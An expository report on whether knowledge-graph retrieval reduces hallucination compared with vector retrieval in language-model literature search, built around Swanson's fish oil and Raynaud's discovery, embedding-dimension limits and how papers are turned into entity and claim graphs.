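# Knowledge graphs and vector retrieval in literature search by language models, and whether following explicit links reduces hallucination

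## Language-model literature search and what counts as hallucination

Language-model literature search is the use of a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to find scientific papers, read them and write an answer that cites them. In vector retrieval, the model searches an index of text passages, and a query returns the passages closest to it in meaning. In graph retrieval, the index holds recorded links, such as which paper cites which or which drug acts on which protein, and the search follows them. Some researchers expect that a model that has to follow these links will also make fewer things up. Whether it does depends heavily on which kind of error counts as making things up, and an old case from medicine helps to distinguish the kinds.

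### Swanson's fish oil inference

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Nobody had published the idea before. He drew the evidence from two groups of papers with different readers, without running an experiment. One group linked Raynaud's to thick blood and platelets that clump together, and the other linked fish oil to thinner blood and less clumping.

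Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on how similar blood changes might relieve Raynaud's, and found virtually no citations between the two groups. Swanson also found no clue to the connection in co-citation (other papers citing both groups together), bibliographic coupling (the two groups citing the same sources) or subject headings. The original search had been trial and error. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes the steps. Swanson searched for Raynaud's and found a few reports of raised blood viscosity and stiff red cells, then searched the literature on blood factors for titles that did not mention Raynaud's and found fish oil.

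An independent group at Albany Medical College ran the clinical test soon after. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long their fingers withstood cold before blood flow stopped. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks, but that is a change from the group's own baseline, and the evidence from the comparison with the placebo is weaker. Among patients with primary Raynaud's (the form that occurs without another disease), five of eleven on fish oil no longer had an attack in the cold test at the six- or twelve-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil (p = 0.05). Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease, did not benefit.

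Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to the journal that had published the 1987 analysis, counted the trial as support for the method, which seems fair. The result is closer to a good hypothesis with one small, favourable trial than to the experimentally confirmed discovery people often describe. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers on Raynaud's and fish oil. Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial, and the fifth reported no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with mixed cryoglobulinemia, a syndrome whose symptoms include Raynaud's.

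### What a research agent does with a question

Suppose someone now asks a research agent, a language model running in a loop with access to search tools, whether anything in the diet could help a patient with Raynaud's. The agent first splits the question into smaller ones, such as what goes wrong in the blood of these patients and which foods alter that. It searches, reads some of the results, notes how the findings connect, and searches again to fill gaps in its notes. It then writes a report with a citation for each claim. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools across the whole research process, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) find that such agents increasingly converge on this cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. The commercial agents in their survey include OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit.

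Agentic search grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program runs a search and pastes the results into the model's input, and the model answers from them. For example, the program might fetch five passages about Raynaud's and then ask the model what sets off an attack. Agentic search repeats this retrieval step and lets each query depend on the last result, so a passage that mentions blood viscosity can prompt a new query about what lowers it.

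A vector index usually returns a chunk, a short passage cut from a document, such as the paragraph of the Albany report that gives the dose. The core of a knowledge graph is a set of nodes joined by labelled links. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the graph's typical unit as a triple of entity, relation and entity, sometimes with a note of where the statement came from. "Fish oil, reduces, blood viscosity" is such a triple. Following one link is called a hop. Swanson's inference takes two hops, from Raynaud's to blood viscosity and from blood viscosity to fish oil.

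Three numbers describe how well a search did. Precision is the share of the returned papers that are relevant, recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search returned, and F1 combines them so that a low value of either drags the score down:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose Swanson's 59 articles are all the relevant literature, and a search returns only the 34 on Raynaud's. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 34/59, or 58%, and its F1 is 0.73. Despite the respectable F1, the search returned no papers on fish oil, so the agent can't derive the hypothesis from the results, however carefully it reads them. A system can get better at finding relevant papers without getting better at answering the question correctly, and the reverse is also possible. Researchers use the same arithmetic for citation F1, which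 combines the share of citations that support their sentence with the share of sentences that have a supporting citation.

### Four kinds of hallucination

A hallucination, in the broad sense needed to discuss most of this literature, is a statement, citation or reasoning step that is false or unsupported by the sources. This definition covers at least four kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

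The crudest kind of hallucination is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, with a plausible title and authors. For example, an agent might cite a 1984 trial of cod liver oil in two hundred Raynaud's patients when no such trial took place. A reader or a program can catch this by looking the paper up. A system that prints only references it has fetched from a database prevents most of these errors, whichever kind of index it uses.

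A real reference that does not support its sentence is harder to catch. For example, an agent might write that fish oil helps patients with secondary Raynaud's and cite the Albany trial, a real paper on the topic that reached the opposite conclusion. Kong and colleagues regard this as the real bottleneck in automated literature review. They argue that retrieval keeps getting easier while faithful use of the retrieved papers stays difficult, and that a result attributed to the wrong source can pass unnoticed into the ideas and manuscripts that build on the review.

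An agent can also invent a link between two real things. Wren gives an example that doesn't involve a language model. Biologists use the gene lacZ for staining, so it appears in abstracts alongside many diseases and proteins that it has nothing to do with. A program that links any two terms that share an abstract will connect them anyway. A language model makes a similar mistake when it writes that one thing causes another because the two are mentioned together.

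The last kind of error is a false conclusion drawn from true facts, where every reference is real, every citation supports its sentence, and each link holds on its own. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) considered cases where A influences B according to one literature and B influences C according to another. They wrote that joining the two does not prove that A influences C, and only suggests something worth investigating. In one of their cases, clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, while an indirect chain through another of the drug's effects suggested that it might make patients' cognition worse. Both lines of reasoning could rest on sound findings. A reader who saw only one of them would come away with a confident answer, and checking the citations would not reveal the problem.

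Abstention, when the system declines to answer, has to be counted alongside all four. Suppose two systems are given the same hundred questions. The first answers them all, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. The second declines 40, gets 54 right and 6 wrong. The second system has cut errors by a factor of five but also gives fewer correct answers, so reporting only one of these results would make it look simply better or simply worse. This matters more than usual for graph retrieval, because an agent that may answer only where a link exists will abstain wherever the graph has a gap. Asked in 1985 about fish oil and Raynaud's, an agent that required a direct link would have reported no evidence, which was accurate but useless.

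### The hypothesis and its rival

The argument for links starts from how language models store knowledge. Jelodar and colleagues point out that a model holds what it has learned implicitly in its numerical parameters, with no explicit record of what relates to what. They think this limits the model's multi-hop inference and verifiable factual consistency, and they see graphs as the natural complement. This argument is based on how the models are designed, so it still needs measurements to support it.

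An agent at the node "blood viscosity" can choose only from the links recorded there, though it may choose a poor one. If the graph stores provenance, each link comes with a paper to check. An agent writing free prose can move from "blood viscosity" to anything that sounds right. The hypothesis under test is that recorded links limit what the agent may assert next, so that it invents fewer steps, and that the benefit grows with the length of the chain.

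Following explicit links can reduce hallucination only if the links are correct and the agent keeps to the path when it writes its answer. Links may be wrong when language models extract many of them from text, and an extraction error looks like any other fact in the graph. Even when both conditions hold, following links should protect best against invented links. It does very little to prevent false conclusions drawn from true facts, and a graph may even make those easier to produce because it supplies many chains that look valid.

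The rival view is that a capable agent does not need the graph. It reads a paper linking Raynaud's to high blood viscosity, searches for what lowers viscosity, and finds fish oil. It then records the link in its notes, next to the passage that supports it. Nobody has to build or maintain a graph in advance, and the agent can find relations that nobody thought to record. However, it has to repeat the search for every question, and nothing outside the agent stops it from recording a link that the passage does not contain.

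Experiments often compare a graph system with one-shot RAG. If the graph system wins, that is only weak evidence against the rival view, which concerns an agent that keeps searching. A more informative experiment would keep the model, papers and computing budget the same and vary only whether the agent follows recorded links or runs more text queries. It would count each kind of error, as well as abstentions.

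### Which index could have found it

Swanson's check of the references had already shown that a citation graph, read one or two steps deep, would have missed fish oil. Small and Garfield (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, objected that Swanson had looked only at short connections. They suggested that a third body of papers, on the blood, might join the two groups through several co-citation steps, but conceded that longer paths would also multiply the candidate hypotheses. Swanson (1989), in *Response*, welcomed the idea and argued that if two literatures are logically connected and hardly anyone has cited them together, the connection is probably new.

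Similarity of meaning also worked poorly. In *Using Latent Semantic Indexing for Literature Based Discovery*, Gordon and Dumais (1998) tried an early precursor of today's embeddings, which places terms near each other if they occur in overlapping sets of documents. They made the task easier by using 809 records that mentioned blood viscosity, so the intermediate link was already supplied. They then listed the terms nearest to Raynaud's that no Raynaud's paper of the period contained. Fish oil was the 1,961st closest term overall, with almost 600 of these new terms ahead of it. Its active ingredient, eicosapentaenoic acid, did much better, ranking 208th among the new terms. It rose to fifth after the researchers picked out possible causes and treatments by hand and removed those that older papers already connected with Raynaud's, but they still called the signal faint.

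Gordon and Dumais suspected that the blood viscosity papers were too narrow a set, so they repeated the exercise on 18,499 records from across medicine. This time the candidates did not include fish oil, but they did include methoxamine, which narrows blood vessels and would make Raynaud's worse. The technique is old and modern embeddings are far richer, so the exact ranks should not carry much weight. The underlying difficulty is less dated, because fish oil is not similar to Raynaud's, and a harmful drug can lie as close to a disease as a helpful one.

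That leaves a graph of entities, where the two-hop path certainly exists, but so do many others. Wren built a network of 112,805 biomedical terms and nearly 11 million associations from 12.9 million MEDLINE records, and ranked every term that shared neighbours with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared neighbours, and 1,512th under a more refined score that favours pairs occurring together more often than chance would predict. Most terms in a network like this are two hops from most others, so Wren saw the problem as judging which implied links deserve a look. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about today's large knowledge networks, and argues that discovery should work over claims and evidence instead of words that happen to occur together. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues took a step in that direction in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition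 of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (2013). Their method for recovering Swanson's associations semi-automatically used typed statements extracted from the literature, together with background knowledge, though they already knew which hypothesis they were looking for.

Swanson found the fish oil connection in 1986 by searching repeatedly and judging which leads were promising. On the rival view, an agent would do roughly the same, so the case counts in that view's favour, though an agent may not judge leads as well as Swanson did. Rerunning the case on a current model would not settle the matter, because the fish oil story is almost certainly in the model's training data.

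## How vector retrieval finds passages, and what it misses

Vector retrieval has changed a good deal since Gordon and Dumais's 1998 experiment, but it still assumes that the passages worth reading lie near the question. This works well for most everyday searches but badly for a question like the one about Raynaud's and diet. A small example with made-up numbers shows why.

### From document to ranked list

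An indexing program first cuts each document into chunks, often a paragraph or two long. A single vector for a twenty-page paper would blur all its topics together, but a chunk also has to be long enough to include context, since a sentence such as "attacks fell by half" is useless without the name of the drug. Many scientific search systems avoid choosing a chunk length by indexing only titles and abstracts, so they can't find a result that appears only in the body of a paper.

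A neural network called an encoder then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, called a bi-encoder. The program embeds all the documents in advance and stores the embeddings in a frozen index, and a query encoder places each new question in the same space. The document encoder therefore has to compress each chunk into one vector before anyone asks a question about it.

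Developers train the encoder on pairs of a query and a passage that answers it. This is contrastive training, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) credits a retriever called DPR with establishing it. For a query $q$ with matching passage $d^+$, the usual loss (InfoNCE) is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q,d^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{d} \exp(s(q,d)/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two vectors, and the sum runs over the matching passage and the other passages in the training batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how heavily near misses count. If $\tau = 0.1$, the match scores 0.96 and two other passages score 0.80 and 0.60, then the fraction is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. Training lowers the loss by making the query's vector more similar to its match and less similar to the other passages. This objective rewards retrieving a passage that supplies the middle step of an argument only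 if the training pairs include such passages.

At search time the similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Comparing the query with every stored vector gives an exact ranking but is slow over hundreds of millions of chunks. Approximate nearest-neighbour search skips most of the comparisons. One common method groups the vectors into clusters beforehand and searches only the clusters closest to the query. Another links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows these links towards the query. Both methods occasionally miss one of the closest vectors. The second method uses a graph, but its links record only that two vectors are close, so this report doesn't count it as graph retrieval.

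Many systems run a keyword search alongside vector retrieval. The standard method, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more, each repetition adds less than the last, and matches in long documents count for less. BM25 can't match different words with the same meaning, so a query for "Raynaud's" misses a paper that mentions only "digital vasospasm". Embeddings handle this better, but they distinguish names poorly. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes vector retrievers that identify the kind of answer needed, such as a place, but return the wrong one. In a search about fish oil, that could mean returning a passage on docosahexaenoic acid for a question about eicosapentaenoic acid.

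Hybrid search merges the two lists. One rule, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a document $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ points from each list and adds them up. A paper ranked third on both lists gets 0.032, while a paper ranked first on one list and missing from the other gets 0.016. Neither keyword search nor vector search is reliably better. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, gave a language model five passages from either BM25 or a vector index and scored its answers to three sets of 500 multi-step questions. In this test the vector index scored higher on all three sets, by 0.611 to 0.545 on the hardest and by less on the other two.

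The last step is reranking, in which a second model processes each of the top hundred or so candidates together with the query and sorts them again. Processing the two texts together lets it distinguish a trial of olive oil from one of fish oil. Reranking is too slow to run over a whole collection, and it can't recover a paper that the first search missed.

### The fish oil case in three numbers

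In this toy index, the three numbers measure how much a text concerns Raynaud's, diet and blood viscosity. Real embeddings are far longer, and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings. The query "Could anything in the diet help a patient with Raynaud's?" gets the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). Every vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the query and the fish oil paper, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36.

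| Invented paper | Vector | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Eating habits of people with Raynaud's | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Cold exposure and attacks in Raynaud's | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Eating habits of office workers | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Raised blood viscosity in Raynaud's | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |
| Fish oil lowers blood viscosity in volunteers | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| How thick blood slows down in narrow vessels | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

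A study of what office workers eat ranks above the two papers that together contain Swanson's inference, because it shares the query's vocabulary, even though it doesn't help answer the question. A search that returns three papers misses both. The last paper explains why viscosity would matter in the fingers, but it scores zero because it resembles neither the Raynaud's part of the question nor the diet part. Returning six papers would solve the problem in this small example, but in a real index thousands of papers on Raynaud's or on diet would rank above these three.

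Vector retrieval can also miss needed passages for much simpler questions. Ming and colleagues cite a benchmark question about whether *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go* has the older director. A vector search may find both film pages but miss the directors' biographies, which contain their birth dates. The question doesn't name the directors, so it has little in common with their biographies.

### Searching again

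The best defense of vector retrieval is that an agent can simply search again. In the toy index, it might next ask what is abnormal about the blood of patients with Raynaud's, a query with the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). The paper on raised viscosity now comes first with a score of 0.96, ahead of the one on cold exposure at 0.80. After reading it, the agent asks what in the diet lowers blood viscosity, with the vector (0, 0.8, 0.6). The fish oil paper comes first with 0.96, ahead of the paper on office workers.

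Neither step needed a recorded link. The agent took the word "viscosity" from one paper and used it in the next query instead of following a link. The film question works the same way, since a film page names its director and the agent can search for that name. Ming and colleagues, who built a system of linked pages and argue for links, concede that search quality is less of a bottleneck once an agent can judge a page after reading it and make up for a poor ranking over several rounds.

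The weak point is the second query, because the agent had to decide to ask about the blood. It could just as reasonably have asked about nerves, hormones or vessel walls, and those searches would also have returned papers that looked relevant. A language model's background knowledge makes good guesses more likely, especially in a well-studied field. It probably helps least when the connection is new, which is the case Swanson cared about.

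### Lists that stop at k

A top-k search returns k results whether the collection holds three relevant papers or three thousand. Wikum and colleagues count a median of 529 relevant documents per query in TREC-COVID, a test collection of pandemic research. For the median query, a list of 100 results can contain at most 19% of the relevant documents. Using a minimum score instead of a fixed length does not solve the problem. In the toy index, any threshold low enough to admit the fish oil paper also admits the one about office workers.

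Growth of the collection makes this worse, even when the new documents are irrelevant. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, study this effect, known as drowning in documents. They measure how far relevant documents stand out from the rest:

$$G = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma_-}$$

The numerator is the gap between the average scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, and the denominator is the spread of the irrelevant scores. The chance that a random irrelevant document outscores a relevant one falls roughly as $\exp(-G^2)$, up to a constant in the exponent. This chance never reaches zero, so a larger collection tends to contain more irrelevant documents that outscore the relevant one. If one irrelevant document in 10,000 outscores the paper someone needs, about five rank above it in a collection of 50,000, and about a thousand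 in a collection of ten million. When S and colleagues mixed general web passages into SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, recall@10 (the share of relevant documents found in the first ten results) fell by roughly 20%.

In a literature review, a claim like "no trial has tested this" is therefore unreliable if it rests on a vector search alone. An agent can rephrase the query, but the results don't show whether it has found everything. A graph can at least list every link recorded for a node, though it will miss any that nobody recorded.

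### The dimension limit

The number of dimensions in an embedding also limits which documents a vector index can return together. With one-dimensional embeddings, three papers A, B and C would lie on a line in that order. A query on the line can have A and B as its two nearest papers, or B and C, but never A and C, because B is always closer to the query than at least one of them. More dimensions allow more combinations. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) worked out how many dimensions are needed to allow every combination.

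They consider $n$ documents and require that for every possible set of $k$ of them, some query ranks exactly that set on top. The lowest score inside the set must beat the highest score outside by at least $2\gamma$, so that a little noise doesn't upset the order. Take two different sets. One document belongs only to the first set and another only to the second, so the two queries must rank this pair in opposite orders, each by a clear gap. That forces the query vectors to lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. A ball of radius $\gamma$ around each query vector then overlaps none of the others, and all the balls fit inside a single ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing the volumes in $d$ dimensions gives

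$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, an index needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return every possible pair. It needs at least 425 for every set of 100 and at least 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Indexes for web-scale search mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. Nearly all of these possible sets are random combinations of papers that nobody would ask for, so the bound doesn't show that ordinary search fails. Weller and colleagues think requests for unusual combinations are becoming more common, because people and agents now write queries with several conditions joined by "and" and "or".

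To test this on real models, the researchers built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short invented profiles, each listing fewer than 50 things a person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes X?", which is trivial for a human reader to answer from the profiles. Each query has two correct answers, and all the answers come from the same 46 people, paired in almost every possible way. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the work, reports that the best embedding model (Promptriever) found 19% of the answers in its first 100 results and Google's Gemini Embeddings found about 10%, compared with nearly 90% for BM25. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read the 46 profiles directly, answered all 1,000 queries correctly. BM25's success depended on exact wording. When the researchers replaced the items in the 46-profile version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while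 the score of the embedding model Qwen3 fell by 39%.

Several groups replied in 2026 that LIMIT's difficulty has little to do with dimension. S and colleagues point out that five dimensions are enough for it. They number the documents 1 to $n$ along a line. For any $k$ of them, some polynomial of degree at most $2k$ is positive at those numbers and negative at all the others. The polynomial's $2k+1$ coefficients form the query vector, and the powers of a document's number form the document vector. With $k = 2$, each vector has five numbers, however large the collection. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, likewise find that the dimension needed grows with $k$ and not with the number of documents.

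This doesn't contradict Weller's theorem, because the construction doesn't keep a clear gap between relevant and irrelevant documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, analysed a construction of this kind, and for 50,000 documents their formula guarantees a gap of only about $10^{-20}$, too small to be useful in practice. They also show that the widest possible gap needs a dimension of order $k \log(n/k)$. Because of the logarithm, a collection can grow a thousandfold and need only modestly more dimensions, which helps to explain why vectors of about 1,000 numbers work for billions of items.

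Wikum and colleagues then tested the limit on ordinary benchmarks. They kept each index fixed and computed, for every test question, a query vector that ranked its correct documents as high as they could. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors reached recall of at least 95%. Vectors from actual query encoders rarely reached 50% and often fell below 25%, even after fine-tuning (further training on the task). The document vectors were therefore usable, and the low recall came from how the encoders represented the questions. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions whose answers share few keywords with them, a fine-tuned model reached 98% on its training questions and 25% on new ones.

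The toy index has the same problem. A query vector of (0.4, 0.4, 0.8) would rank the fish oil paper and the paper on viscosity in Raynaud's joint first. But to produce that vector from a question about Raynaud's and diet, the encoder would already need to have learned that viscosity connects them, which an agent can learn by reading.

Evidence for the dimension limit hasn't disappeared. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches by hand and put 40.2% of them down to too few dimensions. *Learning to Select* (2026) points the other way, since it could discard 60 to 80% of the dimensions for each query with little or no loss on standard tests. Queries with several conditions are a more serious case. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, prove that for some queries made of $m$ conditions, each with several acceptable values, a single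 vector needs a dimension that grows exponentially with $m$. A multi-vector model, which keeps a small vector for every word or word fragment, needs only polynomial size. It compares each query vector with its best match in the document and averages the results:

$$S(Q,P) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \max_{p \in P} \, q \cdot p$$

For systematic reviews, librarians write queries that combine terms with "and" and "or", such as "(Raynaud's or vasospasm) and (fish oil or eicosapentaenoic acid)". On a shopping benchmark built from queries of this form, multi-vector models scored about twice as high as single-vector models, even after fine-tuning. An agent can often avoid this weakness by running the parts as separate searches and comparing the results.

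The dimension limit is proven, but on balance it is a poor explanation for most missed papers. When a vector search misses a bridging paper, the more likely cause is that the question didn't contain the information the encoder needed to place it near that paper.

### Citation links inside the vectors

A contrast between vectors and links is also less clean than it looks, because the best-known encoders for scientific papers learned from citations. *SPECTER* (2020) trained a model on triplets: a query paper $P^Q$, a paper $P^+$ that it cites, and a paper $P^-$ that it does not. The loss is

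$$L = \max\{\, d(P^Q,P^+) - d(P^Q,P^-) + 1,\; 0 \,\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. It falls to zero once the cited paper is closer than the uncited one by at least 1. After training, the model needs only a title and abstract, so it can place a new paper that nobody has cited yet. Its successor SPECTER2, which Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues (2022), in *SciRepEval*, released along with a benchmark, used six million triplets from 23 fields. An experiment that compares a citation graph with SPECTER2 is therefore comparing two uses of the same kind of link.

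Citation training doesn't seem to make these encoders better at search than general ones. *SemCSE* (2025) compared encoders on that benchmark. On the search tasks, SPECTER2's basic version scored 78.4, a general model with a fifth as many parameters scored 79.6, and a very large general model scored 82.8. SPECTER2 was level with the very large model at judging whether two papers are related, a task closer to its citation training.

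Yoo (2026), in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, tested how much of the citation structure the vectors preserve. Yoo grouped 3.58 million papers into sub-fields and then into narrower research agendas, using direct citations, shared references and co-citations. For 1.6 million of these papers, Yoo looked up the ten nearest neighbours under four encoders. About half of the neighbours belonged to the same sub-field, but only 15 to 21% shared the agenda, with SPECTER2 lowest at 15%. The agenda figures are low partly because of the study's design. Agendas with more than one paper average 19 papers, and fewer than half of all the papers were in the search pool, so a typical agenda could not have filled all ten places. This doesn't affect the ranking of the encoders, and SPECTER2's last place is surprising because it was trained on citations.

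SPECTER2's choice of negative examples may be part of the reason. According to *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025), up to four of the ten negatives for each query paper are two citation links away, meaning they are cited by papers that the query paper cites. Training pushes these negatives further from the query paper than the papers it cites directly. If a paper on Raynaud's cited one on viscosity, and that one cited a study of fish oil, the fish oil study could be a negative example for the Raynaud's paper. Swanson's two literatures also had virtually no direct citations between them, so few if any positive examples would have pulled them together. Even when training brings two papers close, their vectors don't record which one cited the other or why, so an agent has no link to follow or check.

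## How papers are turned into a graph

An agent can only follow links that someone or something has recorded. Authors record citations in their reference lists. A language model now extracts most other links from the papers, and its mistakes go into the graph too.

### Citations, entities and claims

| Graph | Node | Link | Origin of the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation graph | A paper | One paper cites another | Authors' reference lists |
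| Entity graph | A thing, such as a drug, protein or disease | A relation, such as "reduces" or "causes" | Extraction from text, sometimes combined with databases |
| Claim graph | A statement made in a paper | One statement supports, contradicts or serves as a premise for another | Extraction from text |

A citation link almost always correctly records that one paper lists another, but it doesn't show whether the citing paper agrees with the cited one or what it took from it. Swanson had found that the citation graph of 1986 also couldn't represent the fish oil connection.

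An entity graph can easily represent Swanson's argument linking fish oil to Raynaud's. *FORUM*, a paper on a knowledge graph of chemicals and diseases, traces a more detailed chain than the one through blood viscosity. Fish oil is rich in eicosapentaenoic acid (EPA), which makes platelets less likely to clump and raises production of PGI3. PGI3 is an analogue of PGI2, which widens blood vessels and is a treatment for Raynaud's. The graph contained all the parts of this chain, though its developers already knew which chain they were looking for. Cameron and colleagues divided Swanson's argument into 19 associations and recovered 14 of them.

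A claim graph could hold more of the argument. One node might be "blood viscosity is higher in patients with Raynaud's than in healthy people", another "fish oil lowers blood viscosity in healthy volunteers", and an inference could take both as premises. But no paper had drawn that inference in 1985, so a claim graph built then would have contained the two statements unlinked. An entity graph links them automatically because both triples contain the node "blood viscosity". Entity graphs can connect separate literatures this way because short nodes recur across papers and whole statements rarely do, but they omit most of the papers' detail, which claim graphs keep.

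### From a sentence to a link

Suppose a paper reports: "Twenty volunteers took the capsules daily. After six weeks their blood viscosity had fallen, but it did not fall in the olive oil group." A program first splits the paper into passages that a model can process carefully. A reader who sees only the passage above can't tell what "the capsules" contain, so the program also has to replace such phrases with the names they stand for. The pipeline in *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (2025) also breaks long biomedical sentences into simple ones. Two annotators judged that the chosen model extracted relations correctly from 99% of a sample of 100 simple sentences. Without the preparatory steps, recall fell below half. In *AutoQG*, Hu (2026) instead adapted the prompt to the section of the paper and extracted 243,000 triples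 from over 4,000 papers.

The model then returns triples. From the fish oil passage it should produce "fish oil, reduces, blood viscosity", but it might also produce "olive oil, reduces, blood viscosity", which contradicts the passage. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", from which an extractor may record that he did. Its system avoids this error by not extracting relations. Instead, it links each entity to the sentences and passages that mention it, and a model reads the relations from that text later.

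Most entity graphs store relations, and many restrict them with a schema, a list of the permitted types of node and link. Without a schema, the same relation may be stored as "reduces" from one paper, "lowers" from another and "has a favourable effect on" from a third, and a query for one of these misses the others. But a schema and its filters also discard true statements. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), filtering raised the share of correct triples from 94.05% to 98.96%, but it kept only 84.7% of the correct triples that the schema could express. The pipeline discarded 14,503 correct triples in total, of which about 10,300, by subtraction, didn't fit the schema.

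Next, the program has to merge different names for the same thing, a step called entity resolution. If "EPA" and "eicosapentaenoic acid" remain separate nodes, a path that reaches one can't continue along the other's links. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes a system that puts names in lower case, trims spaces and removes punctuation. This merges "Fish Oil" with "fish oil", but it can't match "EPA" with "eicosapentaenoic acid". Merging too freely is just as bad, because it creates false links. EPA also stands for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and merging the two meanings would create a false two-hop path from fish oil to pesticide regulation.

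*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a safer rule. Its program merges two mentions of a method or dataset only if both are matched to the same paper in Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers. This works for machine learning methods, which usually have a paper that introduced them, but not for a concept like blood viscosity, which has no such paper.

Some pipelines also try to add missing links. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, a language model proposes more links if fewer than 80% of a paper's entities are linked to another entity. Its prompt highlights up to 20 of the unlinked entities. The program checks that both entities in a proposed link came from the paper and that the link isn't a duplicate. It doesn't check whether the relation is correct, so a model told to connect unlinked entities could plausibly invent some of the links.

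The graph can keep pointers to the source text. *AutoGraph-R1* (2025) distinguishes a graph that holds the knowledge, where the answering model reads only triples, from a graph that indexes the original passages. The index is safer because a model that opens the passage can read the words "did not fall". A table by Bonifati, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, lists 27 methods. Fifteen return passages of text, alone or with parts of the graph, and the other 12 return only parts of the graph or tree.

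Finally, when a new paper repeats a relation already in the climate graph, its identifier and supporting passage are added to the existing link. Only 11% of the links extracted from 2,000 publications had two or more supporting papers. Even those links may rest on one piece of evidence, since the graph doesn't distinguish the paper that made a finding from later papers that restate it.

### The Large Knowledge Model

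Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Knowledge Model*, describe a claim graph built with these steps. It holds about 1.4 billion claims, from preprints and from journals in fields ranging from mathematics to environmental science, and agents can already query it. The last column illustrates its node types by showing how it might store the Albany trial of fish oil.

| Object | Content | Possible entry for the Albany trial |
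|---|---|---|
| Question | A research problem, part of one, or an open question | Does fish oil help patients with Raynaud's tolerate cold? |
| Claim | A self-contained statement, used as a premise or conclusion | Median time before blood flow stopped rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish oil group |
| Inference factor | A connection from an ordered set of premises to a conclusion, with the method | Random assignment to fish oil or olive oil |
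| Reasoning chain | The steps from premises to conclusion | Measure, treat for six weeks, measure again, compare |
| Setting | The conditions under which a claim holds | Twelve capsules a day |
| Highlight or weak point | The strongest support for an argument, or its main vulnerability | Only 32 patients |

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash builds each paper's graph in stages from the full text. It first extracts the paper's problem, conclusions and open questions. For each conclusion, it then reconstructs the reasoning and identifies the premises, evidence and weak points. It rewrites the claims so that they make sense outside their original paragraphs, and a structural check follows. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind most language models, produced twelve reasoning chains, five highlights and four weak points. One weak point is that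 the translation results come from single runs.

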